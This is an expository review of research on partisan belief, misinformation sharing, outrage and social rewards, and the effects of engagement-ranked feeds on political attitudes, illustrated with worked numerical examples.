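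Researchers reused the gun-control table in a set of experiments that separated what people had learned from what they were willing to say. They let participants study the table, took it away, and then offered some of them ten cents for the correct answer, so the money could not affect how anyone had read the table.

Without payment, people who opposed carrying concealed guns were 14.4 points more likely to answer correctly when the answer suited them. With payment, this gap disappeared. Among supporters, the gap was 12.0 points without payment and 13.9 with it. So some of the apparent bias in how people read the study was bias in how they answered, but only among opponents, and the researchers could not say why. People offered payment were also more inclined to rate the study as unconvincing when it went against them, as if to dismiss a result they had admitted.

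Many partisan beliefs are sincere. Matthew Graham and Omer Yair (2023) tried several ways of discouraging insincere answers about the 2020 US presidential election, and concluded that most Republicans who said fraud had decided it believed it. Erik Peterson and Shanto Iyengar wanted to find out whether partisans believed the false statements they endorsed in surveys, or endorsed them because doing so had no consequences (PsyPost, *The partisan divide in factual beliefs is not just insincere political cheerleading*, 2020). When they paid people to answer questions about facts then in dispute, partisans still looked for congenial information and sincerely adopted mistaken beliefs from it.

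Paying people for correct answers seems to weaken partisan belief least when the claims are new to them. *Partisan belief in new misinformation is resistant to accuracy incentives* reports an experiment in which 350 Americans judged 20 short messages summarising obscure research findings with a political slant, half of them altered to contradict the research. Half of the participants could earn ten cents for each correct judgement, but this did little to weaken partisan belief. Someone who half-remembers the unemployment rate can give a better answer for money, but people who have never heard of a finding can only go by what seems plausible, which differs between the parties.

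### When a false belief pays

Wrong beliefs usually harm the person who holds them. Kahan and colleagues argue that on public questions the harm falls almost entirely on other people, which is why motives can interfere with judgements of truth. One person's opinion about climate change has no noticeable effect on the climate, but an opinion their group rejects could lose them friends, trust and perhaps work.

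Suppose a voter has a one in ten million chance of deciding an election, and the worse result would cost each of the country's 300 million people $10,000. A mistaken belief that changes this vote costs the voter a tenth of a cent on average. Almost any loss of standing in their group would matter more to them. Yet the average cost to the whole country is $300,000, and each other voter who makes the same mistake can add a similar amount. Kahan and colleagues compare the situation to a tragedy of the commons, in which each person does what suits them and everyone ends up worse off.

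In *Socially adaptive belief* (2021), the philosopher Daniel Williams argues more generally that people's beliefs can respond to social rewards and penalties as well as to evidence, especially where mistakes have few practical consequences for the believer. This can happen without a deliberate decision. A person may find some conclusions uncomfortable, examine them more closely, and feel relieved when they find a flaw.

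If this argument is right, the lean should appear only in beliefs that mark group membership, and Kahan and colleagues stress that such beliefs are rare. Americans of both parties agree, for example, that antibiotics cure bacterial infections. But we would expect much the same pattern if the explanation based on trust were right, because the sources each party trusts also agree about antibiotics.

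Wanting to keep their standing in a group may not explain why people believe its claims, because they could say the right thing without believing it, as some did with the crowd photographs. Sincere belief may still be safer, since pretending for years is tiring and friends may notice. This is plausible, but experiments that last a few minutes can't test it.

The gun-control experiment didn't measure the social costs either, and the pressure was inferred from participants' political outlook. *Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?* questions whether the mechanism Kahan describes involves motivation at all. People who defer to others with similar values would show the same pattern without fearing anyone's disapproval. Deference might also explain why better-educated Republicans are more likely to reject climate science, since they know better what their trusted sources say.

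Group-serving beliefs can also seriously harm the people who hold them. Jacob Wallace, Paul Goldsmith-Pinkham and Jason Schwartz (2023) compared deaths among registered voters in Ohio and Florida during the pandemic. Once all adults could get vaccinated, the rate of excess deaths was 43% higher among Republicans than among Democrats. The study didn't record what individuals believed or whether they had been vaccinated. But if beliefs about vaccines caused part of the difference, the low risk of harm from being wrong can't fully explain why people hold group-serving beliefs. Williams's argument still holds if people underestimated the danger, or if they cared more about their standing than about a risk that was small for most. Mistaken trust is a more direct explanation, because people who think a vaccine is dangerous have good reason to avoid it.

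*The Fairest Test* describes an experiment that tailored counterarguments to issues each participant cared deeply about. Mild counterarguments made people less certain and weakened their opinions, but vitriolic ones strengthened their opinions. Concern for standing could explain this, since giving way to a hostile argument should be more humiliating. Someone reasoning only about evidence might also take abuse as a sign of an unreliable source, but that is a better reason to ignore an argument than to hold the original opinion more strongly.

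## Why people share what they have not checked

In the experiment that included the caravan headline, whether a headline was true strongly affected how accurate people rated it but had very little effect on their willingness to share it. Yet when Pennycook and colleagues asked the same people how important it was to share only accurate news, the most common answer was "extremely important". In a second survey, 401 Americans rated accuracy as more important for sharing than whether a story was interesting, funny, surprising or on their side politically.

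People may share unchecked claims because they aren't thinking about accuracy, want to show which side they are on, or share out of habit, though fear of looking foolish should discourage them. Some people also share a claim to find out whether it is true. *No one is immune to misinformation* asked subscribers to a fact-checking newsletter why they had shared things they were unsure about. About 38% wanted a second opinion, 37% found the claim interesting and 12% found it entertaining. People who see the claim later may never learn why the first person shared it.

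### Not thinking about accuracy

Pennycook and colleagues argue that social media makes people think about things like pleasing their followers, so they overlook accuracy even if they care about it. If so, reminding people about accuracy should improve what they share, even without information about any particular headline. To test this, the researchers asked some participants to rate the accuracy of one non-political headline before asking what they would share. In two experiments, the gap between willingness to share true headlines and false ones was 2.0 and 2.4 times as large with this prompt as without it. In a later experiment, rating how funny a headline was had no such effect. People who received the prompt didn't say afterwards that accuracy mattered more to them, so the prompt probably changed what they were thinking about rather than what they valued.

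Pennycook and Rand (2022), in *Accuracy prompts are a replicable and generalizable approach*, pooled all 20 accuracy-prompt experiments that their group had completed between 2017 and 2020, with 26,863 participants. On a scale from 0 to 1, average willingness to share false headlines was 0.341 without a prompt and 0.309 with one. For true headlines, it was 0.396 without a prompt and 0.404 with one. Pennycook and Rand describe this both as a 10% fall in the sharing of false headlines and as a 72% increase in sharing discernment, the gap between willingness to share true and false headlines. The second percentage is much larger because the gap without a prompt was only 0.055.

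A 10% fall could still matter for a claim that is close to growing. If everyone became 10% less likely to share a claim with an R of 0.9, R would fall to 0.81 and the average number of shares would drop from 10 to about 5. For a claim with an R of 0.5, the average would drop only from 2 to 1.8. This assumes that prompts reach everyone and change real sharing as much as they change survey answers.

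Prompts reduced sharing most for the headlines that people found least plausible, so they offer little protection against plausible falsehoods. In the eight experiments that measured attentiveness, the prompts also had no detectable effect on the third of participants who failed most of the attention checks.

The pooled experiments all came from one group, so independent replications matter. Roozenbeek, Freeman and van der Linden (2021), in *How Accurate Are Accuracy-Nudge Interventions?*, repeated an experiment on Covid-19 headlines from *Fighting COVID-19 Misinformation on Social Media*. They found no significant effect among their first 701 participants, so they added 882 more. In the combined sample, the difference between willingness to share true and false headlines was d = 0.14 with the accuracy prompt and d = 0.10 without it. The original figures were 0.14 and 0.05, so the prompt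 had less than half as much effect in the replication. The combined result was statistically significant, but the test did not correct for the researchers having looked at the data twice.

Researchers have also disagreed about whether accuracy prompts work for Republicans. The two sides settled part of the dispute with a joint analysis, *On the Efficacy of Accuracy Prompts Across Partisan Lines*, of 21 experiments with 27,828 people. They analysed the data in 70 ways because the answer could depend on choices such as how to define a conservative. Prompts improved sharing discernment among Republicans or conservatives in all 70 analyses. The effect differed significantly between the parties in half of them, and the most common prompt, which asks people to rate a single headline, worked better for Democrats. So prompts seem to work for Republicans, though perhaps less well.

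To test actual sharing, Pennycook and colleagues sent private messages to 5,379 Twitter users who had shared links to Breitbart or Infowars, two right-wing sites that fact-checkers rate as untrustworthy. Each message asked the user to rate the accuracy of one non-political headline. The researchers randomised the date each user was messaged, so they could compare users who had just received a message with those who had not yet received one.

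On days when people would have tweeted anyway, the message raised the average quality of the news sources they shared over the next 24 hours by 4.8%. Their average had been 0.34 on a scale where Infowars scored 0.02 and the New York Times 0.93, so a 4.8% increase would bring it to about 0.36. The message improved the quality of sources in retweets without comment but not in posts that people had put some effort into, as one would expect if inattention was the problem.

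Another experiment, with 710 people, estimated how much sharing of false headlines comes from inattention. Some participants rated each headline's accuracy just before deciding whether to share it. This reduced sharing of false headlines by 51%, and the researchers attribute that portion of the original sharing to inattention. Another 33% came from people who rated the headline accurate, and 16% from people who rated it inaccurate but were still willing to share it.

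The 16% may understate how often people share things they don't believe. Someone who has just told a researcher that a headline is false may be embarrassed to share it. Someone who wants to help their party may call a headline accurate for that reason, and so be counted as mistaken. Participants also had no followers watching, so they had little to gain by showing loyalty. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement from the American Psychological Association, gives more weight to loyalty. It cites an analysis in which a model based on partisan motives explained the sharing of misinformation better than any other single model.

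### Showing which side one is on

Sharing is usually public, so others can learn something about the sharer from it. If people share partly to show loyalty, posts that praise their side or attack its rivals should be shared more. Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden (2021), in *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media*, analysed 2,730,215 Facebook posts and tweets by American news outlets and members of Congress. They counted several kinds of emotional words and references to each party, including politicians' names and labels such as "leftist".

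| Each additional word | Change in shares |
|---|---|
| About the other party | +67% |
| Negative | +14% |
| Moral-emotional | +10% |
| About the account's own party | +5% (not clearly different from zero) |
| Positive | −5% |

The 67% is roughly the increase in the number of shares. Rathje and colleagues describe it as an increase in the odds of sharing, but they modelled the logarithm of the number of shares. The increase was 41% for news outlets and 99% for members of Congress. Each word about the other party also roughly doubled the number of "angry" reactions on Facebook and increased "haha" reactions.

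People can mention a rival without attacking them. One of the most shared posts was a liberal outlet's announcement that President Trump had been impeached, which was major news regardless of why people shared it. Famous names don't explain the whole pattern, because party labels alone predicted a 91% increase in sharing per word. But the researchers couldn't see who was sharing the posts, and people may have found their rivals' misdeeds more interesting.

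The headline experiment provides better evidence that party affects sharing separately from belief. When a headline agreed with a participant's politics, willingness to share it rose nearly twice as much as ratings of its accuracy did. Mistaken belief alone is unlikely to explain that difference.

People can show loyalty by supporting their own group as well as by attacking rivals. *Ingroup solidarity drives social media engagement after political crises* examined posts by partisan accounts around the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump on 13 July 2024 and Joe Biden's withdrawal from the election eight days later. Hostility towards the other party was normally the best predictor of engagement, but solidarity became a much better predictor immediately after a threat to a party's own leader. Unlike a general taste for anger, a wish to show loyalty could explain this change, because the best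 way to show loyalty depends on what is happening to the group.

### Sharing by habit

People form a habit when they repeat a rewarded action in the same setting until the setting alone prompts the action. If likes and comments create a habit of sharing, people with the strongest habits should respond least to what a headline says. Ceylan, Anderson and Wood (2023), in *Sharing of misinformation is habitual, not just lazy or biased*, showed Facebook users 16 headlines with a share button below each. They measured habit by asking people how strongly they agreed with statements such as "Sharing news on Facebook is something I do automatically".

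In a second study, of 839 people, those with strong sharing habits shared 42% of true headlines and 26% of false ones, while those with weak habits shared 13% and 3%. The 15% with the strongest habits accounted for 30% to 39% of all shares of false headlines, depending on how the researchers measured habit. But people who share more of everything will account for a large part of the false headlines shared even if they are as careful as everyone else.

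Habitual sharers were less careful by one measure but not by another. People with strong sharing habits were 1.6 times as likely to share a true headline as a false one, while people with weak habits were more than four times as likely. But the gap in percentage points was larger for people with strong habits, at 16 points compared with 10. Ceylan and colleagues compared odds, so they concluded that habitual sharers were less discerning. In their first study, which had only 200 people, habitual sharers did worse on both measures.

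Transparent Replications' *Report #12* (2025) found serious problems with the second study. The cutoff for a weak habit was below the lowest possible score, so the figures for that group are a statistical model's predictions about people who couldn't exist. One of the four questions meant to measure sharing habits asked about reading news. Ceylan and colleagues also claimed that thinking about accuracy did not deter habitual sharers, but their results do not show this. Rating accuracy first reduced the sharing of false headlines from 13% to 9% overall, and they found no clear evidence that it worked less well for people with strong habits. Ceylan and colleagues dispute how serious the problems are.

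A third study compared how often people shared headlines that suited their politics and headlines that didn't. People with strong habits shared 45% of the headlines that suited them and 16% of the others, while people with weak habits shared 21% and 3%. Someone trying to show loyalty would have little reason to share the other side's news, so some of this sharing probably had another cause. But Transparent Replications found many of the same problems in this study, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

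### The cost of being caught

Most people are reluctant to share false news. Altay, Hacquin and Mercier (2022), in *Why do so few people share fake news?*, argue that this is because sharing it damages their reputation. In four experiments with 3,656 participants, people trusted a media outlet or individual less for sharing fake news, even when the news suited their own politics. A source lost more trust by sharing one fake story among real ones than it gained by sharing one real story among fakes.

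It can be reasonable to give one false story more weight than one true story when judging a source. Suppose a reader thinks a friend is either careful, in which case 2% of what they share is false, or careless, in which case 30% is false. One false story multiplies the odds that the friend is careless by 0.30 ÷ 0.02 = 15. One true story multiplies the odds that the friend is careful by only 0.98 ÷ 0.70 = 1.4, because careless people also share many true stories. It would take about eight true stories to offset the false one.

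This only deters people who think others will notice. Asako, Kamijo and colleagues (2026), in *Fighting Fake News with Peer Feedback*, modelled people who receive news from sources that may be unreliable, decide whether to share it, and then get feedback such as likes or negative comments. The model predicts that people with unreliable sources will learn to stop sharing, and that false news will spread more when people care about their reputation than when they care about accuracy. In practice, one reason could be that people who care about accuracy hold back doubtful stories even when nobody is likely to check them.

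People can also have more than one kind of reputation. Altay and colleagues measured how much participants trusted a source. Someone who shares a dubious story about a rival party may lose that kind of trust but still seem more loyal to their own side.

### Why a doubtful case can outrun a clear one

In *The Toxoplasma Of Rage* (2014), the blogger Scott Alexander proposed that the most controversial cases spread furthest, even though they are often poor examples of the problem campaigners want to expose. His first example is the animal-rights group PETA, which offered to pay the water bills of poor families in Detroit if they stopped eating meat. The offer annoyed many people, but it got PETA attention that more careful charities rarely receive.

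He argues that supporting a cause shows loyalty to a group only if outsiders are unlikely to support it. Suppose that 95% of a group's members and 90% of outsiders would condemn a clear injustice. If a stranger is equally likely to be a member or an outsider, seeing them condemn it raises the chance that they are a member from 50% to only 51%. But if 40% of members and only 5% of outsiders would take up a doubtful case, seeing the stranger take it up raises the same chance from 50% to 89%.

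A disputed case can also spread because opponents share it to attack it. Suppose each share reaches 50 supporters and 50 opponents. If 1.2% of the supporters pass it on and none of the opponents do, each share leads to an average of 0.6 new shares (R = 0.6), and the story soon dies out. If 1.2% of the opponents also pass it on with an angry comment, R is 1.2 and the story spreads. Campaigners then get more attention for their cause but also create more opposition to it.

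Alexander compares the police killings of two black men in 2014. Among white Americans who expressed an opinion, 63% sided with Eric Garner, whom an officer choked in New York, while 73% sided with the officer who shot Michael Brown in Ferguson, Missouri. Garner died first, but Brown's death got far more attention. This is weak evidence that divisive stories get more attention, because the cases differed in other ways and Alexander chose them after he knew which had become the bigger story. He also reports that his most divisive blog posts got about 16,000 views each, compared with 2,000 for posts about charity, but his readers may like arguments more than most people do.

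Rathje and colleagues' finding that posts about rivals get more shares, comments and angry reactions fits his hypothesis, but they counted mentions of the other party and didn't measure how strong the evidence was for each story. They also couldn't tell whether opponents were spreading the posts. Brady and colleagues' study of moral contagion counts somewhat against that part of the argument, since moral-emotional words predicted retweets better within each political camp than between them. The rise of solidarity after the events of July 2024 also suggests that political posts can do well without attacking the other side.

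Researchers could test this better by taking one accusation against a political rival, varying the strength of the evidence, and recording who shares each version. If Alexander is right, weakening the evidence should sometimes increase total shares, and much of the increase should come from people who reject the accusation.

### What might change sharing

These explanations are mostly compatible. Likes can build a habit of sharing, and people who share out of habit may not stop to think about accuracy. Pennycook and colleagues themselves suggest that people overlook accuracy partly because they are thinking about their followers and their group. The explanations differ mainly over what people would do if they did stop to think. Someone who had been inattentive would hold back a story they doubted, but someone determined to help their side would share it anyway.

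If inattention is the main problem, platforms could show occasional accuracy prompts. *Examining accuracy-prompt efficacy in combination with using colored borders* tested them in a more realistic setting and found that they improved the quality of the news people shared but did not affect what people liked. A single prompt has a weaker effect than asking people to rate every headline, which halved the sharing of false headlines but would be tiresome on a real platform.

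Because people care about their reputation, asking them to vouch for what they share may make them more careful. In one of the experiments in *I Think This News Is Accurate*, endorsing a story's accuracy made people less willing to share fake news and slightly more willing to share real news, with little effect on sharing overall. Vouching should work less well for someone whose friends care more about loyalty than accuracy. To change what people share out of loyalty, the group itself would have to start giving members credit for being right, even when the truth helps its rivals.

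If habit matters most, the remedy is to change what people get rewarded for. In a fourth study, Ceylan and colleagues rewarded some participants for accurate sharing over 80 trials, and they report that people can learn sharing habits that respond to truth. Advanced Science News reports that Wood suggested platforms add buttons such as "trust", "distrust" and "fact-check". On a real platform, however, the same friends and followers who now press "like" would be pressing "trust", and they might use it to reward whatever suits their side.

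## How social rewards and ranking systems strengthen the pattern

Likes and shares help a post spread and show its author what an audience wants. Many platforms then put the posts they expect people to react to near the top of the feed, where more people can see and like them. This creates two feedback loops, because reactions shape both what people learn to post and what the software learns to show.

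### What likes teach people to post

Psychologists often describe learning from rewards with a simple rule:

new expectation = old expectation + α × (reward received − old expectation)

The difference in brackets is called the prediction error. The learning rate, α, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how quickly expectations change. Suppose someone with a learning rate of 0.2 expects 5 likes for an angry post and gets 10. They will expect 5 + 0.2 × 5 = 6 likes next time. If their angry posts keep getting 10 likes, the expectation rises to 6.8, then 7.4, and gradually approaches 10. If their calm posts still get 5, and they care about likes, they will probably start posting more angry ones.

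In *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks* (2021), Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues looked for this kind of learning in 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 people. About half had tweeted about Brett Kavanaugh's confirmation to the US Supreme Court, and the rest about United Airlines forcibly removing a passenger from a plane. The researchers trained a program to detect moral outrage using 26,000 labelled tweets.

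When someone's outraged tweets got twice as many likes and shares as usual, they expressed 2–3% more outrage the next day they tweeted, or 102 to 103 outraged tweets where they would have posted 100. The estimate allows for how much people tweeted, how many followers they had and how much feedback their other tweets received. A big news story could produce a similar pattern by making outrage more popular one day and more common the next. The result held when the researchers allowed for differences between days, but they can't establish from tweets alone that the likes caused the outrage.

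Brady and colleagues argue that such small effects can add up. They may, but the main estimate covers only the following day. The effect was also weaker among people who had been tweeting for longer, which suggests that it levels off. The learning rule predicts this pattern because people's expectations adjust to their rewards over time.

In two experiments with 120 people each, the researchers controlled how many likes participants received. Participants scrolled through a feed, then spent 30 rounds choosing which of two political tweets to post, one outraged and one neutral. When outraged tweets earned more likes, people increasingly chose them. In the second experiment, some participants earned more likes for neutral tweets and learned to choose those instead. However, the researchers told participants to get as many likes as they could, so the experiments show that people can learn what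 an audience rewards, whether that is outrage or neutrality, but not how much they care about likes in ordinary life.

People also learn by watching others. Some participants were first shown a feed in which three-quarters of the tweets expressed outrage. In the first round, before receiving any likes, they chose the tweet expressing outrage at odds of about 5 to 1. On Twitter, people with more ideologically extreme networks expressed more outrage, even after the researchers accounted for their own politics, and likes influenced them less. They may have learned to express outrage from the people around them, though people who enjoy outrage may also follow more extreme accounts.

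Likes can affect how often people post as well as what they post. Lindström, Bellander and colleagues (2021), in *A computational reward learning account of social media engagement*, analysed more than a million posts by 4,168 people on Instagram and three discussion forums. They adapted a model of how quickly a rat presses a lever for food, with this prediction error:

δ = R − C ÷ τ − R̄ × τ

Posting again quickly takes more effort, while waiting means missing out on likes. The combined loss from effort and missed likes is smallest when the time between posts is τ = √(C ÷ R̄), where C is the effort of posting and R̄ is the person's average net reward. If the average net reward quadruples, the best gap between posts halves.

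Instagram users waited about 18% less time between posts, or roughly eight hours less, when their average reward was high than when it was low. On the men's fashion, women's fashion and gardening forums, the gaps were 8% to 18% shorter. For each 1% increase in average reward, Instagram users shortened their gaps by 0.34%, less than the roughly 0.5% implied by the formula for the best gap.

Lindström and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 176 people could post memes whenever they liked for 25 minutes. The average gap between posts was 10.9% longer when each post received 0 to 9 likes than when it received 10 to 19. This is good evidence that getting more likes makes people post again sooner, although a 25-minute session is a limited test of behaviour that usually takes place over days.

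The study did not measure the content of the posts. But an 18% shorter gap between posts means about a fifth more posts, so if outraged posts attract more likes, the people who write them will fill more of the feed even if nobody changes their style.

In *A computational model of reward learning and habits on social media*, Turner, Gunschera and colleagues (2026) found that a mixture of reward learning and habit explained the timing of 2,696 Twitter users' posts better than Lindström and colleagues' model did. Frequent posters relied somewhat more on habit and seemed to react less when a post got fewer likes than they expected. If so, hiding or removing likes might have the least immediate effect on the people who post most.

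Negative feedback doesn't simply reverse the effect of social rewards. Lindström and colleagues cite a study in which people wrote worse posts after receiving negative evaluations, although learning theory would predict an improvement.

### Ranking by predicted reactions

A chronological feed shows the newest posts from the accounts a person follows. In a feed ranked by engagement, software instead predicts how likely the person is to react to each post in various ways and combines the predictions into a score:

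score = w₁ × p₁ + w₂ × p₂ + w₃ × p₃ + …

Each p is the predicted probability of one reaction, such as a like or a reply, and each w is the weight the platform gives that reaction. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) reports that Twitter's system predicted ten reactions in April 2023, including retweeting, replying and lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes.

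In this invented example, a like has a weight of 1 and a reply has a weight of 10.

| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 5% | 0.5% | 1 × 0.05 + 10 × 0.005 = 0.10 |
| Angry | 3% | 2% | 1 × 0.03 + 10 × 0.02 = 0.23 |

The angry post ranks higher even though people are less likely to like it. If a reply counted the same as a like, the calm post would score 0.055 and the angry one 0.050. The angry post ranks higher once a reply is worth more than about 1.3 likes. A company could therefore promote anger without intending to, just by deciding that replies are a good sign of an active platform. The formula also counts a reply that agrees with a post the same as one that calls it disgraceful.

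Ranking also affects the reproduction rate R, because it changes how many people see each share. If 0.8% of viewers pass a post on, and a better position raises the audience per share from 100 people to 150, R rises from 0.8 to 1.2 and the post's spread can grow instead of dying out. The author also gets more likes, which encourages them to write another.

### What Twitter's ranking selected

People who follow angry accounts will see angry posts in any feed. To separate the effect of ranking from that of people's own choices, Milli and colleagues collected two sets of tweets for each of 806 American Twitter users in February 2023: the first ten tweets in the user's ranked feed and the ten newest tweets from accounts they followed. Users then rated all the tweets, mixed together in random order.

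The table shows how the ranked tweets differed from the chronological ones, in standard deviations.

| What users rated | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Anxiety expressed by the author | +0.23 |
| Sadness expressed by the author | +0.22 |
| Strength of political leaning | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards the author's political opponents | +0.24 |
| Reader's own anger | +0.27 |
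| Reader's own happiness | +0.12 |
| Reader's view of the other political side | −0.17 |
| Reader's view of their own side | +0.08 |
| Wanting to see tweets like this, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see tweets like this, political tweets | −0.18 |

Among political tweets alone, the difference in expressed anger was 0.75. Readers might misjudge an author's emotions, especially an opponent's, so the researchers also had the language model GPT-4 rate the tweets' text. The results were similar.

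The last two rows matter most for judging the ranking system. People slightly preferred the tweets it picked overall, but they liked its political picks less than the political tweets they would have seen in chronological order. Twitter's own tests had found that people spent more time on the site with the ranked feed, so time spent was a poor guide to whether they wanted the political tweets that feed showed them.

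Milli and colleagues then built a third feed from the same tweets, using the ten that each user most wanted to see. It was less angry, partisan and hostile than the ranked feed, but almost entirely because it contained fewer tweets from the other side and less hostility towards the user's own side. The proportion of tweets attacking the other side stayed about the same. Asking people what they want may therefore produce a feed that is more pleasant but also more group-confirming.

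One variation avoided much of this problem by breaking ties between tweets a user had rated equally in favor of the less hostile ones, instead of at random. This greatly reduced hostility without showing users more content from their own side. The researchers had only about 20 tweets per person to choose from, half of them already selected for engagement, so a platform with thousands of candidates might do better. People might welcome polite posts from opponents if they saw any.

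The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general, and rating every tweet differs from scrolling past most of them. The chronological feed is also an imperfect comparison, because people often start following accounts that a ranking has shown them, so the feed may already reflect some of the ranking's influence.

### Why people react to posts they don't want

In *The Psychology of Virality*, Rathje and Van Bavel (2025) call the gap between what spreads and what people say they like the "paradox of virality." They describe a survey of 511 Americans in which respondents believed that negative and divisive content spreads widely on social media but thought that accurate, positive and nuanced content should spread instead.

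That survey is weak evidence about anyone's own tastes. People know they are supposed to prefer nuance, and what they think should spread in society can differ from what they enjoy reading. Economists often trust the preferences people reveal through their behaviour over the ones they state. By that standard, someone who says they hate political fights but reads them every evening wants to see them.

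Behaviour can also be a misleading guide to what people want. Rathje and Van Bavel point out that 70% of smokers say they would like to quit, and few people would conclude from their smoking that they are lying. They compare some social media posts to a car crash, which people look at without wishing for more crashes. Someone who replies to correct a false claim may even want fewer posts like it, but the software records the correction as engagement.

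A small number of very active people may also account for some of the gap. Rathje and Van Bavel cite an estimate that about 0.1% of Twitter users share about 80% of the misinformation there, so it could spread even if most people disliked it. They also report that uncivil tweets get more total likes but fewer likes per retweet, which suggests that their like counts depend more on a large audience than on wide approval.

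A loud minority helps explain counts of likes and shares, but it can't fully explain Milli and colleagues' result. They asked people about the tweets in their own feeds, which Twitter had chosen by predicting each person's own reactions. This part of the gap is between how a person reacts to tweets and what the same person says about them, so lapses of self-control and critical replies explain it better than a loud minority does.

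Giving people what they say they want doesn't necessarily reduce engagement on a platform. Rathje and Van Bavel describe field experiments in which people who unfollowed highly partisan influencers felt less hostile towards the other party, were happier with their feeds and were just as active on social media. But people who volunteer for such an experiment may be unusually tired of politics, so a company that removed the same accounts for everyone might get a different result.

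### Do ranked feeds change political attitudes?

Showing people more hostile posts might not change what they think. Milli and colleagues asked how users felt right after reading each tweet, and those feelings may fade.

Andrew Guess and colleagues (2023) tested longer-lasting effects in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* They worked with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, to switch some consenting users of both platforms to a chronological feed for three months during the 2020 US election. Those users spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. Those on Facebook also saw less uncivil content. Users' political attitudes did not detectably change, including how polarised they were on issues and how they felt about the other party.

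In a companion study, researchers removed reshared posts from some Facebook users' feeds. These users saw less political news, including less from untrustworthy sources, but the researchers again detected no effect on their beliefs or opinions.

These results are evidence against the idea that people quickly become less hostile when a ranking system is switched off, but they are weaker evidence that ranking has no effect. The chronological feed removed some uncivil posts and added some untrustworthy ones, so any effects could have partly cancelled out. Participants had also used ranked feeds for years before the study. Everyone else on the platform still had the ranked feed, so politicians and news outlets had as much incentive as before to write posts that would rank well. Testing what happens without that incentive would require changing the feed for the whole platform.

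*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) examines the effects of switching ranking on. In 2023, the researchers randomly assigned 4,965 active American users of X, formerly Twitter, to a ranked or chronological feed for seven weeks. According to Nature Asia, the earlier studies with Meta could not determine whether ranking had shaped people's views before the experiments began.

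According to *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, people who switched from a chronological feed to the ranked one became more active and somewhat more conservative. They were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, such as inflation and immigration, and 5.5 points more likely to consider the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. Switching from the ranked feed to a chronological one had no comparable effect.

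One reason for the difference is that people keep following accounts they found through the ranked feed. Gauthier and colleagues conclude that initial exposure has lasting effects on people's attitudes and on whom they follow, although they detected no effect on partisanship. This is a good explanation for why the Meta experiments found so little, but it doesn't show that the same thing happened on Facebook. The shift to the right may also be specific to X in 2023. A ranking that promoted different accounts could have moved people to the left or had no effect.

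Both of these experiments changed the whole feed, whereas Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues (2025) changed only the position of hostile political posts. During the 2024 presidential campaign, 1,256 X users installed a browser extension that used a language model to find posts expressing antidemocratic attitudes or hostility towards the other party. For ten days, it moved these posts down the feed for some people and up for others. Feelings towards the other party became warmer when the posts moved down and colder when they moved up, by about two points on a 100-point scale.

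Two points is a small change, but the experiment was short and altered only one part of people's media use. This experiment is the most direct of these tests because it targeted hostile posts and left most of the feed alone. The result suggests that a platform could reduce hostility a little through ranking, which a return to chronological order does not reliably do.

### How much remains without ranking

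The preference for negative and arousing stories is much older than ranked feeds. Offline gossip is often about people's bad behaviour, and positive gossip is rare. In the 1800s, critics of sensational newspapers called them yellow journalism. Rathje and Van Bavel mention that religious extremist texts and witch-hunting manuals were among the bestselling books soon after the printing press was invented. They conclude that similar kinds of information spread online and offline because people's attention and social motives are similar in both.

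Famous bestsellers are selective examples because the dull ones are forgotten. More systematic evidence also suggests some continuity. One study found persistent patterns of toxic conversation across 34 years of online discussions. Another found that people who are hostile online tend to be hostile offline too, so the internet may make hostile people more visible without making many others hostile.

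Social media also seems to have changed how some people behave. American politicians became less civil on Twitter from 2009 onwards, partly because uncivil tweets earned them more likes and retweets. Their debates and speeches in Congress showed no such trend, though they should have if politicians had simply become ruder or politics angrier. This fits the idea that politicians learned what their online audience rewarded, but the comparison can't separate the effect of likes from the effect of Twitter's ranking.

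The pattern also varies between countries, which suggests that human nature alone doesn't explain it. Rathje and Van Bavel cite research finding that exciting positive content was more contagious in Japan, while exciting negative content was more contagious in the United States. In Spain, affection for one's own party spread more efficiently on Twitter than hatred of the other one. People in these countries had access to much the same platforms, so local norms and politics presumably affect what content is available for ranking systems to promote.

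Simulations can remove ranking or vary it one part at a time. For *Can We Fix Social Media?* (2025), Maik Larooij and Petter Törnberg filled a simple artificial network with users played by a language model. The users could post, repost and follow one another, and the network had no elaborate system for predicting their reactions. The users still sorted themselves into partisan groups, a few accounts received most of the attention, and more partisan accounts had an advantage. A chronological feed spread attention more evenly but increased the advantage of extreme accounts.

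The likely reason is that reposting is a kind of ranking, since people decide what their followers see. A repost also introduces the original author to people who may start following them, so an early advantage can grow. But the simulated users came from a model trained partly on text from real social media, where people had already adapted to likes and ranked feeds. The simulated users may have been partisan because the people they imitated were. If so, the simulation can't show how people would behave on a network that had never had likes or ranked feeds.

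## What holds such content back

Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) argue in *Epistemic Vigilance* that people must have ways of checking what others tell them, which they call epistemic vigilance. If listeners believed everything that was easy to understand, stirring or flattering, speakers could exploit them so easily that listeners would do better to ignore everyone. The paper compares these checks to walking through a crowd, where people trust strangers not to bump into them but keep an eye on where everyone is going, and watch more closely if someone looks absent-minded or aggressive.

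This is mainly an argument from evolution, and we can learn little from it about how good the checks are. They only have to be good enough for listening to be beneficial on average.

### Three checks and what gets past them

One check is whether a claim fits what the listener already knows. People have to recall related knowledge to understand a sentence, and Sperber and colleagues think that using the same knowledge to test whether it is true takes little extra effort. Someone who believes Gil is a doctor and hears that he is 22 will notice a conflict, because medical training takes years. They then have to doubt either the speaker or their belief about Gil. The test catches claims that conflict with something the listener firmly believes and has in mind. It misses falsehoods on unfamiliar subjects and falsehoods that fit a mistaken belief, as group-confirming ones often do. It can also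 lead people to reject surprising truths.

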